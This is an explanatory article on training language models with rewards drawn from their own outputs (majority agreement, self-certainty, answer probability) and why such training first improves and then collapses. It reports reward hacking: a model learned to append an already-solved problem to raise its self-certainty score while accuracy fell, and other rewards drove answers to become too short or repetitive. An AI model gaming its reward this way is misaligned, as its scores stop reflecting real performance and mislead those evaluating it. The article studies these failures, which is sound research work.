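In maths, training on majority agreement worked almost as well as training on an answer key. Training on self-certainty worked slightly worse in maths but better on code, perhaps because it led the model to explain its reasoning before writing a program.

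Some of these gains probably come from learning to follow the format of the test. The smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K when trained with self-certainty, but before training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. The 3B model had also reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500 after only ten updates with self-certainty, slightly above its final scores.

The same study shows how a model can exploit this reward. When a fixed copy of the original model measured self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current version of the model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues present that setup as protection against exploitation.

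### From early gains to collapse

Later experiments showed that updating the scorer isn't enough. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that Intuitor's self-certainty can keep rising while the model's reasoning gets worse. In one example, average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best point in training to 101.60 at the end, when the model checked its work repeatedly but still gave a wrong answer. The average can also hide individual tokens with very low self-certainty.

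He et al. compared five rewards on a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. When the reward was majority agreement, accuracy on competition maths at first matched or exceeded that from training on correct answers, then fell while agreement kept rising. Nearly every combination of the main training settings they tried eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

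| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority agreement | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy, or high average log-probability | Answers filled with repetition |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Rewarding the product therefore favours short answers. An average doesn't penalise length, so a model can raise it by repeating a phrase, because each repetition is easy to predict.

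### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the failures as sharpening, in which training amplifies the answers that a model already favours. With majority agreement, the most common answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. If the most common answer has probability p, the formula for the ideal result gives it a new probability of

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

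Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, with the rest spread over other answers. If β is 1 and each round starts from the result of the last, the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the right answer's share falls to 4%. If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the right answer's share would have risen to 93% instead.

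According to their theorem, this continues until the model always gives the answer it initially favoured. The theorem assumes only that this answer stays the favourite and that its share rises with every update. Those conditions aren't quite enough, because the increases could keep shrinking so that the share levels off below 100%.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, with a reward based on the average log-probability of an answer. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

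Sharpening is a better explanation for why the gains stop than for why accuracy falls. If the model converged on its initial favourite answer to every question, accuracy would level off at the share of questions where that favourite was right. Accuracy can collapse only if the favourites change, and the theorem assumes they don't. They could change, for example, if training on some questions alters the model's answers to others.

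He and colleagues did find such effects, but they were helpful. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong. The model nevertheless began to answer two other problems correctly. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier test, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

A study by He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong. They recommend these rewards for brief adaptation to a particular set of questions. For longer training, they prefer rewards from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a formal proof, because these checks don't become less reliable as the model changes.

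One of the outside rewards they describe is itself a measure of shared information. A method called RLP has a model reason before it predicts the next part of an existing text, and rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction. GEM makes the same comparison, but with a peer answer instead of existing text. The model can't change the existing text to make it easier to predict, but if the text repeats a common mistake, reasoning that leads to the mistake will still earn a reward.
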